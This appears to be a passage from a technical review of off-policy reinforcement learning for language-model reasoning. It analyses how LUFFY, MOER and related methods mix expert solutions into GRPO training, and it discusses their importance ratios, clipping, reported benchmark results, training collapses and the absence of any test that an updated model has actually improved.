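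The final reward of 0.8 is higher than the 0.58 earned by the policy that produced the data. But a model that had already learned to choose the third action almost every time would drop from nearly 1 to 0.8. Training on old data can therefore produce a model that is better than the behaviour policy but worse than it was before training. Exact importance weights would prevent this, while clipping would only limit how far the model moves in the wrong direction on each batch. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not formally guarantee improvement.

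### Adding an expert's solutions

GRPO learns nothing from a problem the model never solves. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with LUFFY, a method that adds one solution from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, to seven of the model's own answers in each group and calculates the advantages over all eight. LUFFY uses only expert solutions that an automatic checker has marked correct.

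If all seven of the model's answers are wrong, the expert solution has an advantage of 0.875 and each of the model's answers has an advantage of −0.125. If six are right, the expert solution's advantage falls to 0.125, the same as for the model's correct answers. The expert solution's influence therefore shrinks as the model learns to solve a problem.

The ratio for an expert token should be the model's probability divided by the expert's. Yan and colleagues don't have the expert's probabilities, so they set each of them to 1. Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MOER*, do the same and call it "standard practice". It has three consequences:

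- The ratio becomes the model's own probability for the token. If the model and the expert both give a token a probability of 0.5, the correct ratio is 1, but the method uses 0.5.
- PPO's clip can't restrain the update. The ratio never exceeds 1, so it can't reach the upper limit of 1.2, and the lower limit only matters for negative advantages, which a correct solution never has. Yan and colleagues leave clipping out for expert tokens, so no limit keeps the policy close to its previous version on these tokens.
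- The update favours familiar tokens. Its push on a token with probability p is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.001 at p = 0.001. The model therefore learns least from the expert steps it would be least likely to take itself.

To correct the last problem, Yan and colleagues replace p with p/(p + 0.1) in the objective. This makes the push about ten times stronger at p = 0.001 and reduces it to 0.07 at p = 0.5. Without this change, the model's answers quickly became less varied, and the model lost its early lead over ordinary GRPO.

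Yan and colleagues write that setting the probability to 1 preserves their theoretical guarantees. Their theorem shows that the gradient becomes small over time, so training settles down, but it doesn't show that the model improves. The theorem also assumes that the importance weights stay between two positive limits, which the omitted clip was supposed to enforce.

The expert's advantage also depends on who finishes the solution. An expert's first steps receive full credit for the correct final answer, even if the current model couldn't finish from there. This is the same error as using observed returns to credit an early action with an expert's later skill. If the model also learns the later steps, the error may be hidden, as it was in the example with the expert and the novice.

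### Gains and collapses

Yan and colleagues report that a seven-billion-parameter maths model averaged 50.1 on six maths tests when trained with LUFFY, and 45.5 when trained only on its own answers. On three tests of other subjects, it averaged 57.8 with LUFFY and 57.3 without. A weaker model learned nothing from hard problems when trained only on its own answers, but improved with LUFFY. LUFFY's training reward dipped early on, though, while the model adjusted to the expert's style.

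Zhong and colleagues reran LUFFY and several competing methods on the same data. Two of those methods, TRAPO and Prefix-RFT, give the model the beginning of an expert solution and let it continue from there.

| Method | Maths average | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| Own answers only | 45.5 | 57.3 |
| Imitation, then own answers | 48.2 | 44.8 |
| LUFFY | 48.4 | 57.3 |
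| Prefix-RFT | 44.3 | 55.9 |
| TRAPO | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| MOER | 49.1 | 59.0 |

TRAPO's final model scored far below the model it started from. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to TRAPO's heavy use of expert guidance, which supplied up to four of the eight answers in a group. LUFFY also collapsed when they made four updates on each batch instead of two. They write that LUFFY doesn't clip the tokens the model generates itself, although the objective in Yan and colleagues' paper does clip them. MOER clips these tokens and remained stable in the same test.

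MOER starts with the expert's full reasoning and gradually shortens it to the first 10%, leaving the model to write the rest. If the model's completion is wrong, MOER replaces it with the full expert solution. Without this replacement, training collapsed and the maths average was only 46.2, showing that a good beginning didn't guarantee that the model could finish.

Zhong and colleagues call MOER's loss for expert tokens a trust-region loss, but it limits how strongly the objective pushes unlikely tokens, not how far the policy moves from its previous version. They conclude that MOER and its rivals all use softened forms of ordinary imitation on expert solutions. The differences between the leading methods are also small, and MOER beat the best rival in maths by only half a point.

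Another approach is to use an expert whose probabilities are available. *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Han and colleagues, 2025) mixes the current model's probabilities with those of a stronger model that has the same vocabulary, and gives the stronger model more influence where the current model is uncertain. The learner can therefore calculate how likely the mixture was to choose each token. This approach doesn't work for solutions written by people or for model-written text that comes without the model's probabilities.

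### Does any method check the new model?

None of these methods tests whether an update has made the model worse before accepting it. The acceptance rate in Trust Region Masking measures how far apart two policies are, not how well either performs. Zhong and colleagues come closest to such a test by choosing the saved model with the highest validation accuracy. This can avoid a collapse late in training, but it doesn't compare the chosen model with the starting one or give a confidence level for the result.

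Validation on one subject can also miss a failure in another. When Zhong and colleagues applied LUFFY to a general-purpose model, the version they selected averaged 41.5 in maths but scored 2.7 on ARC-c, a multiple-choice science test on which random guessing would score about 25. The model still scored 60.7 on a broader test, so it may have stopped giving answers in the expected form rather than lost its knowledge.

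A proper test would be easier here than with a fixed log, because developers can run both models on new problems and grade the answers automatically. If both models are right half the time, testing each on about 13,500 separate problems would give a one-sided 95% margin of error of one percentage point on the difference. That would take a lot of compute after every update, but it would be practical before replacing one released model with another. The test would work regardless of who wrote the training data.
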